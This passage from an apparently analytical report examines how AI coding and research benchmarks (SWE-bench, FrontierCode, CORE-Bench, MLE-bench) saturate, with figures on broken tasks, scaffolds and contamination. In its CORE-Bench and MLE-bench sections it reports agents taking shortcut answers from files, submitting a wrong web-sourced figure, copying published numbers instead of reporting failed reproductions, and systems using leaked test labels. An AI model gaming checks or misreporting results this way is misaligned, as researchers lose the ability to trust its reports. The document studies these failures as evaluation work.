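METR also found fewer unfair rejections than OpenAI's audit might suggest. It asked maintainers to review a small sample of patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. But unlike OpenAI, METR did not pick the hardest tasks, and a patch can deserve to fail even when the test is unfair.

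All three explanations are probably partly true. OpenAI published its overall findings without its verdicts on individual tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), so nobody outside the company can work out how much each explanation contributes. With those verdicts, anyone could check how the models passed the 82 tasks and whether they did best on the ones whose hidden requirements are easy to guess.

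Clark treats the 6% missing from the score of 93.9% as the ordinary noise of any benchmark, and compares it to ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures in which about 6% of the test labels are wrong or ambiguous. By OpenAI's figures, the noise is more than twice as large. If those figures are right, the score partly measures something other than the ability to fix bugs from their descriptions.

Forecasts built on the score are even more sensitive. In the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, one participant converted SWE-bench Verified scores into 50% time horizons. The rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The participant had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the result "could really be anything".

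### The successor and its audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's contamination check had found that models had memorized some material from SWE-Bench Pro too, but less than from Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later, in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%.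 OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing AI.

If the broken 30% of tasks were out of reach, the maximum score would be 70%, so a score of 80.3% implies at least about 75 passes on broken tasks. But some of these tasks have tests so thin that they can give credit for an incomplete fix. The agents and the researcher put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the maximum to between 75% and 77%, which leaves only four or five points of the score unexplained.

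### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A fix can pass all the tests and still be unusable. METR measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified in the study of AI-written changes it published in March 2026. It had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) review 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers judged them as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The main result counts only patches that had passed the automatic tests.

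Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' automatic scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers.

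The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code to failing to solve the problem. AI researchers write a lot of code for just one experiment, and it matters little if that code ignores a project's naming conventions. Code that passes its tests but does the wrong thing is a much more serious problem.

METR does not see its result as proof of a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released well before the models that saturated the benchmark.

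The gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer is well established for these models, but there is only weak evidence that it was growing. METR estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

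Newer models have been tested against a similar standard on FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and decided what would make a solution fit to merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Besides working correctly, a solution may have to leave unrelated code alone, follow the project's conventions and include tests that would have caught the original fault. A solution that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets.

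The results for one model, Claude Opus 4.8, show how much the choice of tasks and standard matters:

| Benchmark | Score of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2% |
| FrontierCode, all 150 tasks | 51.8% |
| FrontierCode, hardest 50 tasks | 13.4% |

The lowest figure needs some care because it comes from the tasks that proved hardest, and because some of the essential rules concern style more than function. In one task, the agent must create a helper for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but the solution fails because it could go wrong if someone later changed the helper. A maintainer has good reason to object, but a researcher who needs the program to run once might not care.

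Scores on FrontierCode have also risen quickly. In the month the benchmark appeared, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported 29.3% for Fable 5, more than double Opus 4.8's 13.4%. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1, at 54.6%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set, on which the same model scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The new tasks need larger changes, and their descriptions leave out more. For example, an issue may describe a bug in one place, and the agent has to notice that the same bug exists in another and fix both. According to Cognition, models now follow long and careful specifications very well but still have trouble working out what a user wants and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change.

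### What the scores show about coding and about research

The gains on FrontierCode are good evidence that the improvement in coding is real. Cognition has kept the tasks private, so they are much less likely to be in models' training data, and the reference solution usually differs from the fix in the public project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run also scores zero if the agent appears to have looked up a solution online. Memorised answers could therefore hardly account for a doubling of the score.

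Scores on SWE-bench Verified support a strong claim about coding even if OpenAI's audit is entirely right. If Mythos Preview passed all 82 faulty tasks illegitimately, it must still have passed about 388 of the 418 sound ones, or 93%. Memory may partly explain some of those passes too, but few 2024 models could have come close to that score, even though they had the same public code in their training data. In 2025, before any system had done so well, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That judgement holds up, at least for well-known projects and clearly described problems.

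Such repairs are part of AI R&D, where people spend much of their time on code, but no task in SWE-bench includes a step specific to research. About a tenth of the original tasks (229 of 2,294) come from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). Even in those tasks, the agent repairs the library and does not have to design an experiment or decide what a result means.

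In every SWE-bench task, a user has already noticed and described the problem, and a maintainer has shown that it can be solved. When a new training method fails to improve a model, the researcher has to find the problem without knowing whether it can be solved.

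## CORE-Bench: what reproducing a paper's results measures

CORE-Bench is closer to research than SWE-bench because its tasks come from published papers. The agent has to run an experiment and report the results, but someone else has already designed the experiment and got it to work.

### One paper from code to answer

*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a study of CORE-Bench by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), describes a task in which the agent must run a program that trains a classifier and report how well it separates two groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started the program, which crashed while loading the data. The agent traced the crash to the name of its working folder, which was too long for the connections between the program's parallel processes. It switched off parallel loading, ran the program again and reported the result. Much of the work in CORE-Bench similarly involves getting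 old code from finished research to run on a new machine.

Siegel and colleagues took their 90 papers from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish a paper's code, data and software settings as one runnable package. The code is in Python or R. Each paper has a short list of questions about its results, such as the accuracy of a neural network after a certain amount of training, and some answers appear only in a figure. Half of the papers are for developing agents and half for testing them. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks:

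| Level | What the agent receives | What it must do | GPT-4o's score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers | 60.0% |
| Medium | Code, data and a file that rebuilds the original software environment | Run one command and find the answers | 57.8% |
| Hard | Code, data and the authors' README file | Install the software, work out the command, run it and find the answers | 21.5% |

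At the hardest level, the agent isn't given the file that rebuilds the environment, so it must work out which software the code needs, often in versions that are years old. In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half as many tasks without the file as with it. It often kept trying to install the same library until it reached the spending limit of $4 a task. The CORE-Bench scores that people quote, including the one Clark quotes, come from this level.

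To grade the answers, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated the range in which the results of another run should fall. An agent passes a task only if every answer is right. This grading needs code that gives nearly the same result each time, so they screened the papers heavily. From 5,090 packages, they kept only those that ran in under 45 minutes, started with a fairly simple command, labelled their results clearly and worked on the researchers' own machines.

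CORE-Bench therefore tests reproduction, which means running the authors' code on their data. Re-implementation is harder, because the agent must write the code itself from the paper's description of the method. In discovery there is no paper to follow, and nobody knows what the result will be or whether the idea is good. The group's post announcing the benchmark, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), called reproduction "a far more limited task" than repeating a study's experiments, and described AI that automates science as out of reach.

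### How the score rose from 21.5% to 95.5%

By late 2025 the Princeton group behind CORE-Bench was testing many models with one standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 51%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and it did far better. He also found mistakes in the grading. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the benchmark, checked the results with his colleagues and announced them on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). The best score had risen from 51% to 95.5% in about a week, without a new model.

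The rise since 2024 breaks down as follows:

| Model | Scaffold | Grading | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | CORE-Agent | Automatic | 21.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42.2% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Automatic | 77.8% | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95.5% | 17.7 |

On this count, the change of model produced 28% of the rise, the change of scaffold 48% and the corrected grading 24%. The first figure is not purely the model's, because the group had rebuilt CORE-Agent on different software in the meantime. A bigger problem is that the scaffold's contribution depends on the model, as Kapoor's other comparisons show:

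| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.1 scored about 9 points lower. Someone who had used only Claude Code would have credited the newer model with the whole improvement from 42% to 78%, while someone who had used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4.1. The 36 points come from the combination of model and agent, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two. Kapoor was unsure of the cause, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, had begun to hinder stronger ones.

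This affects any forecast based on how fast scores rose. The standard scaffold understated what the newer models could do, so scores were too low for a while and then rose faster than the models' abilities did.

Kapoor's team corrected the grading of nine of the 45 test tasks. In some, the designers' three runs had given identical results, so the grading program rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Others had vague questions with more than one reasonable answer. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers to eight of the tasks and dropped the ninth, whose data was no longer online. That left two tasks that Opus 4.5 had actually failed. If an agent could not pass any of the nine under automatic grading, the highest possible score was 80%, so the score of 77.8% was already close to the maximum.

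These corrections were justified, but they covered only tasks that the program had graded too strictly. Checking failures cannot reveal undeserved passes.

### Shortcuts and the corrected benchmark

To look for both kinds of fault, Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to search the agents' logs for suspicious passes and failures, then read the flagged logs and all the failed runs themselves. Fifteen of the 45 tasks contained errors. Seven had faulty grading, four were impossible, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong answer in the key (the question asked for the highest value on an axis, and the key gave the lowest).

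Twenty tasks, including four of those fifteen, had a shortcut that let the agent get the answer from a file already in the paper's folder, without reproducing anything. One question asked how many counter-arguments of a certain type some researchers had offered against failed replications of their studies. An agent could answer it by counting rows in a data file. Another asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. In all, 31 of the 45 tasks had an error or a shortcut.

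Few of these faults mattered in 2024, because most agents got stuck at installation and never reached a shortcut or a badly graded answer. Nadgir and colleagues argue that designers could not have foreseen most of them, and that a benchmark should therefore be studied, not retired, when it saturates.

They removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Scores stayed high. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task with one scaffold, and several versions of OpenAI's agents passed 38. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, which had "solved" the original benchmark with 95.5%, scored 89.7%, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Shortcuts were common in the original benchmark, but they do not explain why it saturated.

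The group also built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), a suite of 19 tasks, to test whether agents had become good at reproduction in general or only in the original fields. Ten tasks come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve OpenAI agents scored between 84.2% and 100%. These scores suggest that the agents' skill extends beyond the original fields, but each task is worth more than five points, and even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate of 83%. The group also removed five tasks after examining the ones that these same agents had failed. That was reasonable if the tasks were broken, but reviewing only failures tends to push scores up. The type of work is the same as in the original benchmark, so the suite cannot show how agents would do without the authors' code.

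### Reliability, cost and the choice of scaffold

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose both score 90%. One passes the same nine tasks out of ten every time, so its user can learn which task not to give it. The other has a 90% chance of passing any given task, so its user can't predict which ones it will fail, and it would pass ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

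To measure this, Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI agents five more times each on v1.1. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent in which tasks it passed and how much text it used. This suggests that reliability may improve with accuracy, although five agents are a small sample.

The agents were very poor judges of their own work. After each run, the group asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. Underconfidence alone would be easy to correct, but no agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than random guessing. Confidence fell when more of the agent's commands had failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

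A researcher who receives a hundred results from such an agent can expect about seven to be wrong and cannot tell which from the agent's own report. Errors on CORE-Bench show up when the results are compared with the answer key, but new research has no answer key, so somebody has to check the results.

Agents with equal scores can also differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Costs had been falling quickly before then. On the group's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, a run through the original tasks cost $412 with Opus 4.1 and CORE-Agent, and $87 with Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, which also passed many more of them.

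The scaffold still made a large difference on the corrected tasks:

| Model | CORE-Agent | The developer's own scaffold | OpenCode, an open-source scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

Reasoning settings varied a little between these runs, but not enough to explain the pattern. CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.5 also did much better with it than in 2025, when the same pairing scored 42% on the original tasks. The tasks and the grading changed in between, so the 36 points that Claude Code added in December 2025 may have depended as much on the original tasks as on the scaffold. Small changes to a scaffold could matter too. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of OpenAI's scaffold than with a later version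 that let the model stop sooner.

Scaffolds with equal scores can also succeed on different tasks. Opus 4.5 passed 82.1% of the 39 tasks with each of CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but on 12 tasks it passed with only one of the two. For every task, Opus 4.5 succeeded with at least one scaffold, and so did GPT-5.4. This suggests that the models' remaining failures were not due to a lack of basic ability, though getting 100% this way in practice would require knowing beforehand which scaffold to pick for each task.

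Part of the difference comes from how agents respond when the authors' code breaks. Agents passed 95% of the time when they found the cause and fixed it, but only 68% of the time when they gave up on the code and wrote their own version. The gap was just as wide on tasks where agents had tried both approaches. With OpenAI's scaffold, agents chose the direct fix 82% of the time, against 49% with CORE-Agent. Agents probably rewrite code more often when the problem is hard, which may explain part of the gap, but they also do worse when the authors' code is missing altogether and they have to write their own.

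### How much time an agent saves

The study ends with an experiment that tests the speed-up claim on this one kind of work. Five of the authors, all with master's degrees in data science, reproduced one result from each of 20 papers. Ten were prize-winning machine-learning papers and ten came from the social sciences. Two or three people tried each paper, and they were randomly assigned to work with GPT-5.4 or without AI. There were 25 sessions of each kind, with a three-hour limit.

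Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true figure is probably higher, because five of the sessions without AI ran into the time limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the person only had to start the agent and give it the task. In the other six, people stepped in. For example, one agent had run the code on the wrong sample of data. Another worked out that training all 40 models in a paper would take more than ten days, and agreed with the researcher to use models that the authors had already trained.

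The agent helped people more with speed than with correctness. People working with it matched the published result in 18 of 25 sessions, compared with 15 of 25 for people working alone. Excluding the five sessions that ran out of time, the success rates were 72% with the agent and 75% without it.

The participants knew when they were using AI and were testing their own hypothesis, which may have biased the results. The study also used only papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computing, and prize-winning papers may be better documented than most. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that an agent can halve the time a skilled person spends on this job. Nadgir and colleagues point out that the person may also come away understanding the paper's code and data less well than if they had reproduced it by hand.

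### What a known answer leaves out

Reproduction is a real part of research, because researchers with a new method have to compare it with older ones, which usually means getting other people's code to run. The group itself estimated in 2024 that experts spend millions of hours a year on reproduction. Reproduction is also hard for people. In a 2022 challenge, volunteers who had both code and data could not fully reproduce 10 of 28 machine-learning papers, in some cases even after talking to the authors. High scores on CORE-Bench are therefore strong evidence for part of the engineering claim. They show that agents can install awkward software, find the right program in an unfamiliar project, and run it.

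CORE-Bench scores are weaker evidence that AI can automate research because, as with SWE-bench, people had found the answers before the agent started. An independent test shows how a known answer can even mislead an agent. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the code and data behind 54 papers, with 221 results to reproduce. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right. It did equally well on papers published after its training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain the score. It got every result right for only 78% of the papers, which matters here because CORE-Bench asks for only a few selected results from each paper.

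Ten of the 221 results were impossible to reproduce because data or code was missing. Given only the files, Claude Code recognised all ten. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the published paper, its success on these ten fell to 63%, because it tended to copy the paper's number instead of reporting that the result could not be reproduced. Similarly, in the classifier task described earlier, GPT-5.4 with CORE-Agent found an empty data folder, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. An agent that favours the expected answer is poorly suited to checking whether published results are correct.

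Results get much worse when the authors supply less. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, built a benchmark from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and sorted them by what their authors had released:

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent must train the model | 27% |
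| Data only, so the agent must write the code | 15% |

The best agent on the first two groups, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 41% to 12% when it had to write the code itself. No Claude, GPT or Gemini model was tested, so these figures are not comparable with the scores on CORE-Bench, and stronger models would presumably do better. No human tried to reproduce the papers either. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the published number, which could be due to the agent, the hardware or the paper. The drop in a single agent's score is more informative because it shows how much the authors' code helped.

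Salunkhe and colleagues also found that the most common mistake in failed attempts was to implement the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Computing power was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used on average 29% of what they were allowed. Most of the successful runs used the original authors' program. As with the rewrites on CORE-Bench, agents did best when they could stay close to code that already worked.

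A much larger trial supports the same conclusion. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers accepted at ICML, another leading conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that automatic judging confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers, but fully confirmed only 266 (12%). Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The organisers' guide, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, notes that many AI papers come without code. The 12% figure therefore reflects the papers as well as the agents, whereas CORE-Bench excluded papers without code from the start.

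When Kapoor declared CORE-Bench solved, he warned that real papers may be harder to reproduce, because their code can take longer than 45 minutes to run and they can contain more results than the few the benchmark asks for. He did not present the score as evidence that AI could do research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he and colleagues argued that benchmarks can "both overstate and understate" what AI can do in practice, because they favour verifiable tasks. The group has since given agents the research questions behind unpublished papers, whose answers the agents cannot look up.

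## MLE-bench: what a Kaggle medal measures

In MLE-bench, an agent gets a prediction problem from a past Kaggle contest and must do as well as it can, rather than match a published result. Its score depends on how well people did in that contest.

### One contest from description to medal

Chan and colleagues, who built MLE-bench, print the materials for one contest in full. Chemists at four British universities wanted a program to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Calculating this from quantum mechanics takes days or weeks per molecule, so a quick prediction would help drug designers. The contest ended in August 2019 and offered $30,000 in prizes.

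The agent receives the contest's description and data, including the molecules' structures and the correct values for millions of pairs of atoms. It must train a model, use it to predict the hidden values for other pairs, and submit a file with one number per pair. The organisers have already chosen the metric, which measures average error across the types of interaction. In the standard set-up the agent has 24 hours and one graphics chip (GPU). It may not look at other people's solutions or fill in predictions from its own knowledge. It can use a tool to check the file's format, but the tool doesn't score the predictions.

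Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from 10% of the original training data. A program scores the agent's predictions on that set and calculates where that score would have ranked among the human teams' final results.

The rank needed for a medal depends on the number of teams. Bronze goes to the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams, to the top 100 in contests with 250 to 999, and to the top 10% in larger ones. Three contests whose sizes appear in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) show the range:

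| Contest | Teams | Bronze or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting insults in online comments | 50 | Top 20 (40%) | Top 5 |
| Predicting which requests for free pizza succeed | 462 | Top 100 (22%) | Top 10 |
| Recognising icebergs | 3,330 | Top 333 (10%) | Top 16 |

The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal, usually averaged over three runs of all 75 contests. A bronze counts as much as a gold. Chan and colleagues point out that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. Few people have entered that many, and those who did spent years on them, so this comparison is weak evidence that a high score is superhuman.

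Chan and colleagues also sorted the contests by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The 22 Low contests would take under 2 hours, the 38 Medium ones 2 to 10 hours, and the 15 High ones more than 10 hours.

### From 16.9% to 78.2%

Scores have risen at every level of difficulty, but by very different amounts:

| Date | System | Low | Medium | High | All |
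|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | o1-preview with AIDE | 34.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | o3 with AIRA-dojo | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with ML-Master 2.0 | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro with MLEvolve | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with its developer's scaffold | 80.3% | 78.1% | 46.7% | 72.4% |
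| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol taking turns | 84.8% | 80.7% | 62.2% | 78.2% |

*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which compares published results, attributes the 64.4% that Clark cites to Famou-Agent 2.0, running Gemini 3 Pro. In spring 2026 the highest figure on Chan and colleagues' public leaderboard was 77.8%, from a system called Disarray. The leaderboard marks that entry because its developers disclosed that it used leaked test labels. Entrants argued publicly about what should be allowed, and one critic alleged that Famou-Agent 2.0 had used test scores to guide its search.

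That dispute matters less now, because systems without access to the test scores have since scored higher. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the 78.2% in the last row, averaged over three runs of six hours per contest. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours, from one run each. They call 76.0% the highest medal rate reported on the full benchmark, but Li and colleagues had published their 78.2% a month earlier.

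MLE-bench as a whole is not saturated. The best system still fails in more than a fifth of its attempts. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored the published runs of 27 systems and found that medals still divide the top ten into four statistically distinct groups.

Scores on the Low contests are close to saturation. The best systems of February 2026 won medals in 80.3% of attempts, and eight months later Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each working alone, also scored 80.3%. Some of the remaining failures may come from the contests themselves. Chan and colleagues list three Low contests in which the top human score barely differs from the median, so a tiny difference in score decides who gets a medal. A system that missed those three and won medals in the other 19 would score 86.4%, only slightly above the best score in the table. Higher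 scores may be possible, since Orze (2026), an open-source agent project, reported medals in 20 of the 22 contests (90.9%), although from a single run.

Scores on the Medium contests were still climbing quickly through 2026. On the High contests, none of the single models or same-company pairs that Li and colleagues tested scored above 46.7% (7 of 15). Only pairs of models from different companies did better, and the best reached 62.2%.

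### How agents win medals

An agent in a contest can measure its own progress by setting aside some of the training data and testing its predictions on it, which lets it search for better programs. AIDE, the scaffold behind the 2024 record, has the model write several candidate programs, run them, repair the ones that crash and try to improve the ones that score best. It continues until time runs out or it has made 500 candidates. The general-purpose scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tried sometimes stopped within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. Later systems search in a similar way to AIDE. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes up to 500 steps over 12 hours, with three branches running at once.

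Repeating the whole attempt also helped the early agents. To measure by how much, Chan and colleagues ran each agent n times on a contest, counted the c runs that won a medal, and calculated the chance that at least one of k runs picked at random would be a winner:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If 2 of 10 runs won a medal, three attempts would give a 53% chance of at least one medal (1 − 56 ÷ 120). o1-preview's score doubled from 16.9% with one attempt per contest to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o, the weaker model, needed six attempts to match o1-preview's score with one.

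Newer agents gain less from repetition because they win medals in the same contests nearly every time. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a system that won medals in 70.2% of its attempts. Over three runs, it won at least one medal in 54 of the 75 contests, or 72.0%. Its failures were therefore mostly in contests where it never won a medal, and a fourth run would probably have added little.

More time still helps. ScienceFlow had a medal-winning program for 35 contests after four hours and for 54 by the end of its 24-hour runs. Chen and colleagues' system won 53 medals with a 24-hour limit and 57 with a 48-hour limit, but it was run only once at each limit, so some of the gain could be luck. Extra hardware helps only if the agent uses it. In 2024, GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU as with two, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. By 2026, a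 system called MARS won medals in 56.0% of contests on one GPU, and an enhanced version won them in 62.7% on two faster GPUs.

### Whether the search or the model wins the medal

Li and colleagues tested two versions of a DeepSeek model, each with the company's own scaffold and with three scaffolds built for machine-learning contests. They used 16 of the 75 contests:

| Scaffold | Hours | Older model | Newer model |
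|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 6 | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| ScienceFlow | 24 | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 | 6.3% | 37.5% |

With DeepSeek's own scaffold, switching from the older model to the newer one raised the score by 60 points. The best specialised scaffold raised the older model's score by 8 points but lowered the newer model's by 8, even though it had four times as much time. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to outdated instructions and to models being tuned to their developers' scaffolds, much as Kapoor explained Claude Code's advantage on CORE-Bench.

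To make the comparison fair, the specialised scaffolds ran without their stores of contest knowledge in the controlled test. ScienceFlow's published score of 70.2% came from the older DeepSeek model, which scored only 33.3% on the full benchmark with DeepSeek's scaffold. ScienceFlow improved that model's score by far less in the controlled test. Stored knowledge, longer runs and better hardware probably contributed much of the published score, although the 16 contests may also have been an unrepresentative sample.

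The procedure an agent follows can still make a large difference. Chen and colleagues kept the models and tools fixed and changed only how the agent worked on the 22 Low contests. An agent that simply wrote and revised code won a medal with its first complete program in 12.1% of attempts. An agent that first searched the web for suitable methods did so in 28.8%. Their own system, Pro² Agent, lists what is likely to limit performance, gathers evidence on possible remedies and then tests one change at a time. It won a medal with its first program in 57.6% of attempts. After five candidate programs, the three agents had reached 30.3%, 36.4% and 66.7%. Chen and colleagues wrote the simple agent themselves, so it may be a weaker baseline than a scaffold from the model's developer. In other comparisons, the gap between a specialised scaffold and the developer's own is often small. In *MLExpert*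 (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3% on the Low contests with a specialised scaffold and 72.7% with OpenAI's, a difference of one contest.

These results bear on Bradley's argument that AI without creativity would have to search through too many ideas. On hard contests, Pro² Agent reached medal level within five rounds of experiments, whereas MARS typically tried more than 70 versions of its code without consistently reaching that level. Pro² Agent avoided a lot of searching by diagnosing the problem. But the contests had known kinds of solution, many of which the agent could find in the literature, so they are a much easier test of judgement than choosing a research direction.

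The best score came from combining models. In Li and colleagues' system, two agents share a folder of code and results. One runs up to five experiments, then the other takes over with no memory of the earlier conversation. The agent taking over improved on the best result so far in 18.8% of handovers when the two agents came from different companies, compared with 12.4% when they came from the same company. In a contest to predict volcanic eruptions, a pair from different companies ended with an error 46.5% lower than the best of six runs by the same models working alone.

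### The gap between validation and test scores

An agent that has written 100 programs must choose one to submit without knowing their test scores, using only validation scores measured on data it set aside. Each validation score is partly luck, so the program with the highest score is likely to have been lucky. If all 100 programs were equally good and each validation score were typically off by one point, the winner would look about 2.5 points better than it is. The medal depends only on the test score, so this inflation does harm only when it leads the agent to submit a lucky program instead of a better one.

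When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest and graded its current best program every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a winning program with a worse one. This loss now seems small. Li and colleagues' system ends with a review in which one agent chooses among all the programs the pair has written. The review preserved 97.2% of the medals the pair had found, compared with 95.1% without it.

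An agent that can see test scores doesn't have to guess which of its programs is best. It can try hundreds and submit the top scorer, which is why leaked test labels matter so much. Chan and colleagues' results for repeated attempts are somewhat generous for the same reason, because they count a contest as won if any attempt wins, whether or not the agent could have told which one to submit. The human entrants had some help of this kind, since many real contests allowed up to five submissions a day, each scored on part of the test data. Agents in MLE-bench learn only whether their file is valid.

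### What the comparison with people leaves out

Winners of Kaggle contests often explain their methods online, so contamination is as much a worry here as on SWE-bench. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did no better on contests whose pages and discussions seemed familiar to it. Its score was also nearly the same after they rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to disguise their origin (8.5% before, 8.4% after). This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not repeating memorised solutions, but Chan and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for later models. They also warn that a model could learn a winner's general strategy without copying any code, which would be hard to detect.

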